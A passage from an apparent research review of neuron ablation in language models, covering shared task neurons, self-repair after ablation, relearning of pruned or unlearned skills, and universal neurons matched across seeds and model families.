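| Qwen3 8B | 5,529 | 316 (6%) | Near-total loss on almost all tasks |
| Qwen3 14B | 8,396 | 474 (6%) | Near-total loss on almost all tasks |

Onami and colleagues then took the shared neurons off each task's list and ablated the rest. In Olmo, Llama and both Qwen models, accuracy now fell on the task the neurons came from and stayed largely unchanged on the others. In Qwen3 8B, also ablating the 316 shared neurons, about 0.03% of all those ranked, turns a task-specific effect into a general collapse. This fits other evidence that a very small group of neurons can support everything a model does.

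However, a neuron on all seven lists isn't necessarily critical. Every ablation of Gemma 3 removed the 1,310 neurons shared by all the lists, yet the model could still do most of the tasks that the ablation didn't target. Ablating only the shared neurons would show directly which models depend on them.

Two of the three models that looked specific from the start are weak evidence, because they could barely do some of the tasks when intact. Gemma 4 scored 0.8% on PIQA and 2.4% on LexEval, and GPT-OSS scored 5.0% on MedQA. A score near zero can't fall much further, so removing other tasks' neurons will seem harmless. Removing GPT-OSS's PIQA neurons didn't lower even its PIQA score, which rose from 11.2% to 23.1%, and removing random neurons raised it to 38.9%. GSM8K is more informative, because Gemma 4 fell from 79.1% to 1.1% without its GSM8K neurons but still scored 75.0% after losing random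 ones.

The result also depends on how many neurons are removed. Removing the top 1% reduced nearly every score in every model to about zero. Removing the top 0.3% produced specific effects for only one or two tasks in each of five models. Onami and colleagues focused on 0.5% because it gave the clearest effects, so a test on new tasks with the same threshold would be more convincing.

The three law tasks shared relatively many neurons, and ablating one task's neurons had a weak tendency to harm the other two. Shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation because the tasks cover different legal systems and languages. But in four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for MedQA and PIQA, which are also multiple-choice tasks. Some of the "legal" neurons may help the model read a long question and choose an option. Testing legal questions with written answers would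 help separate this skill from legal reasoning.

### What it costs to spare shared neurons

Keeping shared neurons off the removal list protects other skills, but the target skill may need those neurons too. Suppose a model solves a problem when its neurons supply enough support for the right answer, and that the support problems require is spread evenly from 0 to 10 units. For code, 6 units come from neurons that only code uses and 4 from neurons it shares with mathematics. For mathematics, the shared neurons supply 3 of the 10 units.

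| Neurons ablated | Code problems solved | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Code-only | 40% | 100% |
| Code-only and shared | 0% | 70% |

Neither choice removes all of the coding skill and nothing else. Sparing the shared neurons leaves the easiest 40% of code problems solvable, and ablating them lowers mathematics performance by 30%. The OPT results show a similar tradeoff. A 35% loss on code came with a 5% loss of accuracy on general text, a ratio of 7 to 1. Increasing the loss on code to 80% lowered accuracy on general text by another 15%, a ratio of only 3 to 1 for the additional losses. The method first deletes neurons used mainly for code, and later has to delete more neurons that are also used for other text.

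Li, Pang and colleagues found shared neurons that help with one task and hinder another, so ablating a shared neuron can also improve a skill that the experimenter meant to leave unchanged.

*SIMU* (2025) directly compares the two choices in an unlearning method that acts on selected neurons. One version selects only neurons that are critical to the data to forget. The other adds "dual" neurons, which also matter for the data to keep, and selects several times as many neurons in a model with 1 billion parameters. The version with dual neurons worked better, which suggests that excluding shared neurons too strictly can be a mistake. But some of the benefit may come from acting on more neurons.

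The best evidence that sparing shared parts can work comes from individual weights. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) ranks weights by their importance for mathematics and removes from the list those that also rank high for other text. Zeroing the remaining weights eliminated performance on GSM8K, while scores on MMLU and on RACE, a reading comprehension test, fell about as much as after random pruning. When the shared weights stayed on the list, zeroing the top weights destroyed those other abilities too. The method comes close to meeting all three conditions for a clean removal. However, GSM8K normally requires a written solution, whereas MMLU and RACE are multiple-choice tests, so damage to the model's ability to write long answers could produce the same pattern. A written task without mathematics would help test this. The results also use whichever share of weights performed best, out of eight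 between 0.01% and 15%.

Removing the weights selected for one task can impair other tasks, even when the sets selected for each task barely overlap. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), the sets of weights for different capabilities have Jaccard indices below 0.033, yet pruning one set can still impair another capability. A weight may affect a capability indirectly without ranking high for it. Measuring overlap therefore can't replace the table of tasks ablated against tasks tested.

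*SCALPEL* (2026) makes small, structured changes to whole weight matrices instead of removing individual units. It applies this method to 24 tasks in Llama 3.2 1B and reports accuracy on the target task, perplexity and an overall capability score. The intact model has a perplexity of 11.12 and an overall score of 0.497.

| Skill removed | Accuracy on that skill | Perplexity afterward | Overall score afterward |
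|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 82.5% to 57.5% | 11.05 | 0.513 |
| Language understanding | 100% to 96.7% | 13.55 | 0.477 |
| Language generation | 100% to 77.8% | 50.60 | 0.415 |

For translation, the edit had no measurable side effects, but the model kept more than two thirds of its original accuracy. For language understanding, the edit barely reduced accuracy. For language generation, perplexity more than quadrupled, yet the model kept most of its accuracy on the target task. It may be impossible to remove a skill as broad as generating language without harming other skills, because every other task that requires written output depends on it.

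## Whether a removed skill comes back

Even if an ablation removes a skill cleanly, the skill may come back, because other parts of the model can take over from the ablated ones. Some of this compensation happens while the model processes the same input, as later layers respond to the missing activations, and the rest requires further training.

### Compensation within a single run

Suppose a unit adds 0.5 to the score of the right next word, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2. Later parts of the model must have made up the other 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses these numbers to illustrate self-repair. The 0.5 is the unit's direct effect, and the 0.2 is its total effect, which includes the response of later layers. Single-unit ablation measures only the total effect, so a ranking based on it would put this unit below one that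 adds 0.3 and that later layers don't compensate for.

In this made-up example, the rest of the model contributes 1.0. The missing 0.3 could come from a backup, which adds nothing until the first unit is removed, or from a counterweight, which subtracts 0.3 in response to the first unit and stops when that unit is removed.

| Units ablated | Score with a backup | Score with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
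| None | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| First unit | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Backup or counterweight | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ablating the first unit lowers the score by 0.2 in both columns. With a backup, this drop understates the unit's contribution in the intact model, which is the full 0.5. With a counterweight, 0.2 is the correct net contribution, but the unit's own effect in favor of the right word is larger.

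### Measurements of self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer raised the predicted word's score more than usual, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower that score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't depend on training with dropout.

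Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from normalization, the step in which the model divides the residual stream by its overall size before computing scores. An ablation usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contents larger than before. If the right word's score is 15 and the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, a 2% smaller divisor turns the remaining 14.5 into about 14.8. The score falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though no other unit has changed its output.

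A few neurons in the last feed-forward layer also accounted for much of the repair. Most of them had been lowering the correct word's score and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons involved varied from text to text. In one small model, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that counterweights explain self-repair in general. They studied true/false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues turned these neurons' signal down in steps. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer separates true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. They found that a later unit's contribution to the right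 answer roughly follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ marks a counterweight. A backup that switched on only after a loss would produce a bend instead of a straight line. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. This is good evidence for counterweights but a narrow basis for a general explanation, since it comes from one task with a one-word answer and from units chosen because their outputs relate to words for truth or falsity.

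Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe dormant backups instead. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the model's preference for the right name was 2.57, and ablating the three attention heads that normally supply the name changed it by only 0.28. Ablating eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. In the same circuit, Ahmad and colleagues classified seven of the ten heads they could test as counterweights. The factor of 1.9 doesn't settle the disagreement, because joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects in both columns of the table above.

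Whichever account is right, Gong and colleagues' method helps find the units that compensate. It measures each unit's ablation effect twice, with the original set present and with it removed, and ranks units by the increase. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. They tested the method on attention heads, so how well it works for feed-forward neurons is still unknown.

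Compensation may also be a side effect of how layers normally interact. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. When they canceled a layer's contribution, the next layer tended to push in the canceled direction. But GPT-2, which has the best-documented case of self-repair, doesn't show this pattern, so it can't be the only cause.

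Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance, and skill neurons seem to be redundant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which this happens even though nothing compensates for the unit's removal.

### How much fine-tuning restores

In an April 2026 pruning study of Qwen2.5 models for mathematics and code, Siam and colleagues measured recovery at seven levels of pruning. Their selectivity score, introduced in the previous section, compares a neuron's average activation on mathematics or code with its average on reading-comprehension questions and everyday dialogue. The averages cover only the tokens of the prompt, so the score may miss neurons that matter only while the model writes the solution.

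Siam and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring neurons in every layer, then fine-tuned the model on its specialty for two epochs (passes through the training data). Before fine-tuning, this selective pruning preserved more accuracy than random pruning in every model and at every pruning level, though they tried only two random selections. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning.

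| Neurons deleted | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 → 93.1 | 82.5 → 82.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 47.6 → 48.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 → 92.6 | 82.1 → 82.2 | 79.3 → 82.3 | 45.1 → 50.6 |
| 15% | 89.2 → 90.3 | 76.5 → 78.7 | 74.4 → 82.9 | 38.4 → 51.2 |
| 20% | 85.7 → 88.3 | 68.9 → 74.4 | 65.9 → 78.1 | 32.9 → 44.5 |
| 25% | 82.9 → 86.1 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 59.8 → 78.1 | 22.0 → 43.3 |
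| 30% | 68.7 → 80.6 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 51.2 → 72.0 | 19.5 → 32.3 |
| 35% | 57.9 → 73.8 | 22.4 → 51.3 | 43.3 → 68.3 | 6.7 → 31.1 |

Fine-tuning restored 43% to 59% of the accuracy lost by deleting 35% of neurons. It also restored much of the models' lost ability to end their outputs. In the larger mathematics model with 30% of neurons deleted, it reduced the share of outputs that looped or failed to stop from 99.7% to 22.8%.

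However, these models had lost the neurons least specific to the skill. The table shows that a damaged specialist can recover, but it gives little evidence about whether a removed skill returns. Testing that would require fine-tuning the models that lost the neurons most specific to the skill, and Siam and colleagues report no such experiment.

### A lost skill or a broken model

The models that did lose their most specific neurons were close to failure when about 5% of their neurons had been removed, and their output was incoherent by about 10%, or roughly 54,000 neurons in the larger models. The incoherence suggests that they had lost more than their ability in mathematics or code.

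Still, some evidence suggests that the damage was partly selective. The collapsed models' responses on reading questions and dialogue stayed relatively similar to the original ones. Deleting the neurons most specific to those other tasks instead hurt them more and mathematics less. But the selectivity score used reading and dialogue as its comparison text, so the method was designed to spare the neurons active on them. An ability that the score didn't take into account may have fared worse.

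The list of 54,000 deleted neurons could also easily have included some of the few that a model needs for any text. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that disabling three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model raised its perplexity from single digits to tens of thousands. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which processes images and text, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that disabling the same five neurons caused collapse for all ten categories of objects tested.

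The most informative control would be to test the collapsed model on tasks that were not used to choose the neurons, including one that requires long written answers without mathematics or code, and to measure its perplexity on ordinary text. If it does badly on these too, the deletion damaged the model generally, not just the skill. Another check would be to repeat the deletion but keep the neurons that the model needs for any text, similar to the check Onami and colleagues made with shared neurons.

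### Concepts that return in other neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) retrained models after deleting the units most closely tied to a concept. They first fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to label names in news text, then ranked units by how differently each unit responded to place names and to other words. The units appear to be entries of each layer's output vector, not feed-forward neurons. Lo and colleagues zeroed the weights of the top half and retrained the models. They measured performance with F1, which equals 1 when a model finds every name and labels nothing else.

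| Model and units removed | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Removing the top-ranked units took away almost all of DistilBERT's ability, but the model regained nearly all of it within two epochs of training. In DistilGPT2, removing the top-ranked units did little harm, and removing random ones did more. The ranking evidently missed the units that DistilGPT2 relied on, so its result doesn't test relearning.

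In DistilBERT, the neurons most responsive to place names were concentrated in the last layer before pruning, but after retraining they were most common in the fifth of seven levels. Neurons that took on the concept had often responded to related words before. One had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after eight epochs it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues caution that this relationship is loose. If it holds, relearning makes neurons more polysemantic, and pruning the concept a second time would do more damage to other concepts.

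In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), training on corrupted data disrupted a model's mechanism for completing a date range with a later year. Three epochs of training on clean data restored the same attention head and feed-forward layer to their old roles. The corrupted training had altered these parts without deleting them, which may explain why new ones didn't take over.

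### Relearning compared with learning from scratch

Two epochs sounds fast, but DistilBERT had needed only three to learn the task in the first place. Its recovery could be ordinary learning by a model that already knows English. To find out whether information about a skill remained, researchers need a control model that never had the skill and gets the same retraining. If $A_{\text{removed}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{control}}(t)$ are the two models' accuracies after $t$ training updates, the relevant quantity is

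$$D(t) = A_{\text{removed}}(t) - A_{\text{control}}(t)$$

If the pruned model clearly outperforms the control early in retraining, that suggests the removal left some of the skill behind. If the pruned model reaches 80% after 200 updates and the control needs 5,000, most of the skill was probably still there. If both need about 5,000, the recovery isn't evidence that any of the skill remained.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes, as a control, image classifiers retrained without one class, which scored 0% on that class. One relearning method raised their accuracy to about 66% for a typical missing class in CIFAR-10 and 70% in CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. Without the control, such a recovery could look like proof of hidden knowledge.

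*UNO* (2025) makes the same comparison for image generators, counting how often they produce the forgotten class after retraining. Every unlearned model recovered more than the control with celebrity faces but less with handwritten digits, perhaps because unlearning had made the digit class harder to relearn. The models' behavior immediately after unlearning did not reliably predict which outcome would follow.

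A network with random weights is a poor control for a language model, because general knowledge of language speeds up learning almost any skill. A better control is a model that was pretrained on the same data minus examples of the skill, then pruned equally heavily. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses models trained on filtered data as its standard for language and arithmetic skills, though without neuron pruning. The main experiments of Siam and colleagues and of Lo and colleagues lack this control, so they show that performance can recover but not how much of the skill survived pruning.

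### Pruning a capability for good

If other people can train a model's weights, no pruning method can guarantee that a capability stays gone, since even a model that never had it can learn it. At most, a developer can aim to make recovery take as much training as learning from scratch. Removing backups along with the original neurons may help, and selective pruning recomputes its scores after every round for this reason.

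Removal may last longer if users can only send prompts. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used further training, not pruning, to make Yi-6B unlearn the target data, and the model's score on that data fell from 78.9 to 0. Prompt-based attacks didn't restore performance, but retraining the weights did.

A developer's later fine-tuning can also bring a capability back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with a sentence structure similar to the forgotten material restored it more effectively than text on the same topic, so filtering fine-tuning data by topic is not enough to prevent this. Developers should test beforehand how quickly the capability returns when the model is fine-tuned on several kinds of data, and check for it again after each later round of training. The deleted weights should be held at zero during the relearning tests, as if the neurons had been physically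 removed. Otherwise fine-tuning could restore the pruned neurons, and the tests would not show whether the rest of the model can replace them.

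## Whether the same specialization appears across seeds, sizes and model families

If a developer finds the neurons behind a skill in one model, how much of that knowledge applies to another model depends on how the two are alike. They may have the same neurons, meaning that a neuron in one has a close counterpart in the other that is active on the same inputs. They may have only the same kinds of neurons, such as neurons that respond to place names. Or they may divide their neurons among tasks in the same way, for example by each using many of the same neurons for arithmetic and code but different ones for grammar. These similarities can occur separately. For example, two models could both use different neurons for grammar and arithmetic even if no neuron in one had a counterpart in the other.

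The order of the neurons in a layer doesn't affect the layer's output, so neuron 500 in one model has no special connection to neuron 500 in another. This is true even when the models differ only in their seed, the number that determines their random starting weights. Researchers therefore match neurons across models by their activity rather than their number.

### Excess correlation between training runs

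*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds. It computes the Pearson correlation, over 100 million tokens of text, between each neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four. A neuron's closest counterpart is the one with which it has the highest correlation.

With nearly 100,000 candidates, the best match can look good by chance. As a baseline, they multiplied the activations in each layer of the other model by a random matrix, which is roughly a random rotation. Each neuron is then replaced by a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. The mixtures carry about the same information, but none of them is a neuron. If a neuron correlates as well with a mixture as with its best real counterpart, the match is no evidence that individual neurons recur. The excess correlation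 of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two, averaged over the other models $M$:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_{j}\ \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\ \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. The table shows the calculation for two made-up neurons in model a.

| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
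|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, best match | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Neuron A, best match after rotation | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Neuron B, best match | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Neuron B, best match after rotation | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Neuron A has an excess correlation of 0.60, and neuron B has an excess correlation of 0.40. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so only A qualifies, although B also has fairly close counterparts in all four models. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary.

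Gurnee and colleagues found that 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal. They report this as 1.23%, though the counts give 1.27%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The difference between the two GPT-2 models could suggest that universal neurons become rarer as models grow. But GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 36,864 neurons, so something other than size must also matter, and Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open.

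A neuron with a close match in one copy usually had one in all of them. A universal neuron's best correlations in the four other copies differed by only about 0.1 from highest to lowest. The most similar neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

These percentages describe activity on ordinary text, not importance for a task. If sentiment matters at only one token in a hundred, a neuron's correlation depends almost entirely on its activity at the other 99, so two neurons could both predict sentiment well and still fail the test. Correlation also ignores the neurons' output weights, so two neurons could pass the test while having different effects on the model's predictions.

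### Kinds of neurons that recur

Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of the universal neurons into families, using several hundred automated tests and their own inspection:

- Unigram neurons respond to one word or word fragment. They are the most common family and mostly occur in the first two layers, often with several near-duplicates. Some respond to a single letter and to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron.
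- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for instance if it contains a comma.
- Position neurons depend on how far into the text a token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical text or places in Canada.

None of these neuron families corresponds to a task such as judging a review or deciding whether one sentence implies another, though a negation neuron could be useful for both.

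Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. The inputs to the other neurons' activation functions roughly follow a bell curve. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training penalized large weights in these models, so these neurons presumably improve predictions enough to offset the penalty.

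Some kinds of neurons recur across models even where few individual neurons have counterparts. Gurnee and colleagues examined the output weights of all neurons, universal or not. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while suppression neurons lower it. Prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the middle of the network until the last layers, where suppression neurons outnumber them. This pattern was nearly identical in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and similar in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The depths at which these roles appear therefore seem far more reproducible than the individual neurons.

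Suppression neurons are active more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. They may keep the model from becoming too confident, which would fit the counterweights that researchers found in studies of self-repair. Entropy neurons affect confidence without favoring any particular token. Their large output weights enlarge the residual stream, so when the model rescales it, the differences between the tokens' scores shrink and the prediction usually becomes less certain. Both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium contain an entropy neuron and a second neuron with the opposite effect.

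### Universal neurons during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the five copies of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens and checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. The table shows the share of neurons that were universal at three thresholds for excess correlation.

| Point in training | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
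|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 75% | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the share, so the trend is more informative than any single percentage. Most of the increase must have happened before the first checkpoint. The shares also aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in the same model, because Nandan and colleagues apply the threshold to each pair of models rather than to the average over four.

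Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers the figure was above 90%. Persistence was lowest in the middle layers. If universality were reassigned at random, about 5% would persist. The true stability is probably higher than 80%, because a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost even though it has hardly changed.

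Zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions and raised its loss much more than zeroing non-universal ones. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. However, it is unclear how many non-universal neurons were zeroed for comparison. Nandan and colleagues describe the control group as all of them, but removing about 94% of a model's feed-forward neurons could hardly have the minimal effect they report, so the group was probably much smaller. Universal neurons also have larger weights than most, so zeroing them should do more damage. The experiment measures next-token prediction on general text and does not show which tasks suffer.

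### Matching neurons across families

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the comparison to different families and much larger models. They matched neurons between Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models of similar size, from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. Because these families split text into tokens differently, the study compared activations over the stretches of text between token boundaries that both models share, and averaged a neuron's activation where a stretch contained several tokens.

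Two neurons match if each is the other's nearest neighbor, meaning that neither has a higher correlation with any other neuron in the opposite model. Take three neurons in each of two models, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A1 matches B1. A3 matches B2 even though their correlation is only 0.3, because neither has a better option. A2 has no match despite its correlation of 0.7 with B1, because B1 correlates more strongly with A1. The rule can accept weak pairs because it sets no minimum correlation, and it can also reject near-duplicates.

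Counting matches between models also needs a control, because about half the neurons would have a match even if all the correlations were independent random numbers. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one of the two models, so that the models' activations no longer corresponded to the same text, only 20 to 100 matches remained. Untrained networks also had few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with model size. Trained pairs have thousands of matches without shuffling, so nearly all of these must come from shared responses to the text.

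The share of recurring neurons depends heavily on the criterion. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different seeds had 3,156 matching neurons (8.6%), but only 1.26% of the model's neurons passed Gurnee and colleagues' test.

Comparing models from different families seems to reduce the number of matching neurons surprisingly little. Pythia-160M had 2,672 matches with GPT-2, about 85% as many as with another copy of itself, although the two families differ in their training text and tokens. Much of what these neurons respond to therefore seems to come from features common to large collections of text, though the counts don't show how many of the same Pythia neurons matched in both comparisons.

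### More matches but a smaller share

As models grow, the number of matches increases more slowly than the number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues fit the relationship with a power law,

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

where $R$ is the number of matches, $N$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. The language models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of matches grows by a factor of $50^{0.6}$, or about 10, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. With an exponent of 0.5 it falls to 14%, and with 0.7 to 31%.

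The fits are very close, but some curves have only three or four points. A separate comparison within one family is useful because it holds the training data and amount of training fixed. The table gives the number of matches between two Pythia seeds at the end of training.

| Pythia model | Neurons | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
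| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent is 0.68, so the falling share can be explained without differences between families or training recipes. The counts settled after about 17% of training. In the two largest models, they were much higher near the start. The 410M model had 9,770 matches after 1,000 steps, 3,787 after 10,000 and just over 5,000 from 25,000 steps onward. Perhaps both copies first learn the same simple word statistics and then diverge, but the counts alone can't establish that.

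Near-duplicates could also contribute to the falling share. If a large model has ten similar neurons for a feature where a small model has one, many of the ten will lack a mutual nearest neighbor even though the models share the feature. Dravid and colleagues repeated two of their comparisons with a looser rule, under which two neurons match if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbors. They found more matches but similar exponents, so near-ties for the top match are unlikely to be the main cause.

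### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with superposition. They assume that a network always has more features to represent than neurons, and that the features differ in importance. The feature of rank $r$ has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, equal to the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature supplies three quarters of the neuron's variance.

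Independently trained networks should agree on neurons with high isolation, because the same feature dominates them. Neurons that mix many features are unlikely to match because each network mixes them differently. The network divides a limited amount of isolation among its features so as to maximize

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings less and less benefit. At the optimum, every isolated feature must gain equally from a little more isolation, so $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ has the same value for all of them. If $r_0$ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, then

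$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

and all less important features stay in superposition. Adding up these scores gives a total that grows roughly as $r_0^{\beta}$. Since the total is proportional to $N$, $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features above any fixed isolation score.

With $\beta$ = 2 and $r_0$ = 10, the top feature has an isolation score of 99, the fifth has 3 and the eighth has 0.56. If a match requires a score of at least 1, seven features qualify. Doubling $r_0$ to 20 requires a little over four times as many neurons. The fifth feature's score then rises to 15 and 14 features qualify, but their share of the neurons falls by about half.

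A power law can follow from the model's simple assumptions, but the model doesn't predict the observed exponent. An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 requires $\beta$ to be between about 1.4 and 2, and Dravid and colleagues don't measure $\beta$ independently. The model also depends on superposition being widespread, which Cammarata and others dispute.

A better test of the hypothesis is its prediction that matched neurons become more selective in larger models while the rest do not. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by how much a neuron's output weights favor a small set of tokens. The average for matched neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while the average for the others stayed near zero. Image models showed a similar split when GPT-5.4 judged whether the images that most strongly activated a neuron shared a single feature.

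The average selectivity of matched neurons could rise with model size even if no neuron became more selective. Suppose matching mostly picks the most selective neurons, and the share it picks falls from 15% to 5% as models grow. The average would rise because only the most extreme cases remain in the group. Comparing the most selective 1% of all neurons at each size, matched or not, would help distinguish this effect from a real increase in selectivity.

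### More neurons for code and mathematics

The capacity model also implies that larger models should have room for neurons devoted to rarer material. To test this, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated each matched neuron most strongly. They sorted these passages into code, mathematics, formal or scientific text, general prose and conversation, then divided each category's share of the passages by its share of all the text. Code makes up 12% of the tokens, so if 24% of the passages were code, the ratio would be 2.

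Among matched neurons, code and mathematics were increasingly overrepresented in larger Pythia models, while general prose and conversation declined. Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons did not show this pattern. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data, so their shift is unlikely to come from larger models seeing more code.

The mathematics category contains only one dataset of automatically generated problems, while scientific papers full of equations count as formal text. Some of the "mathematics" neurons may therefore respond to the format of those problems. Strong activation on code also shows only selectivity, as defined in the report's first section, and doesn't establish that a neuron helps the model write programs.

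Dravid and colleagues used the average activation of one matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. The neuron reached an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript and 0.06 for random selection. They chose both neurons using other text, so the high score isn't due to picking the neuron that did best on the test. But this is a single example of a selective neuron, and the test only measures recognizing JavaScript, which is much easier than writing it.

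Matched neurons were ablated only as a group, in Pythia-160M. Zeroing all 2,672 neurons that matched GPT-2 raised perplexity sharply, and far more than zeroing equally many unmatched neurons from the same layers. This control is clearer than the one in the GPT-2 follow-up, but it doesn't account for differences in activity or weight size. A rise in general perplexity also can't show which skills the neurons support.

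### Whether localization weakens with size

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) comes closer to testing task neurons at different model sizes. It studies semantic roles, or who did what to whom, when and where. The model reads a sentence such as "The dog took a long walk in the park" and a question such as "Who took a walk?", and has to mark the answer in the sentence. Here the answer is the dog, which is the agent.

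They trained four small models from scratch and also used GPT-2 and Pythia. In each model, they selected at most 20 feed-forward neurons per layer whose activity separates the roles. In their own models, they zeroed these neurons' weights before fine-tuning on the task. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they trained only the input embeddings and a small output layer, then zeroed the neurons without further training. The table gives the change in F1, in points out of 100, on questions about the relevant role.

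| Model (parameters) | Agent neurons ablated | Time neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, 0.4M | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 3.2M | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Own model, 18.9M | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 56.7M | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, 124M | −9.4 | −0.5 |
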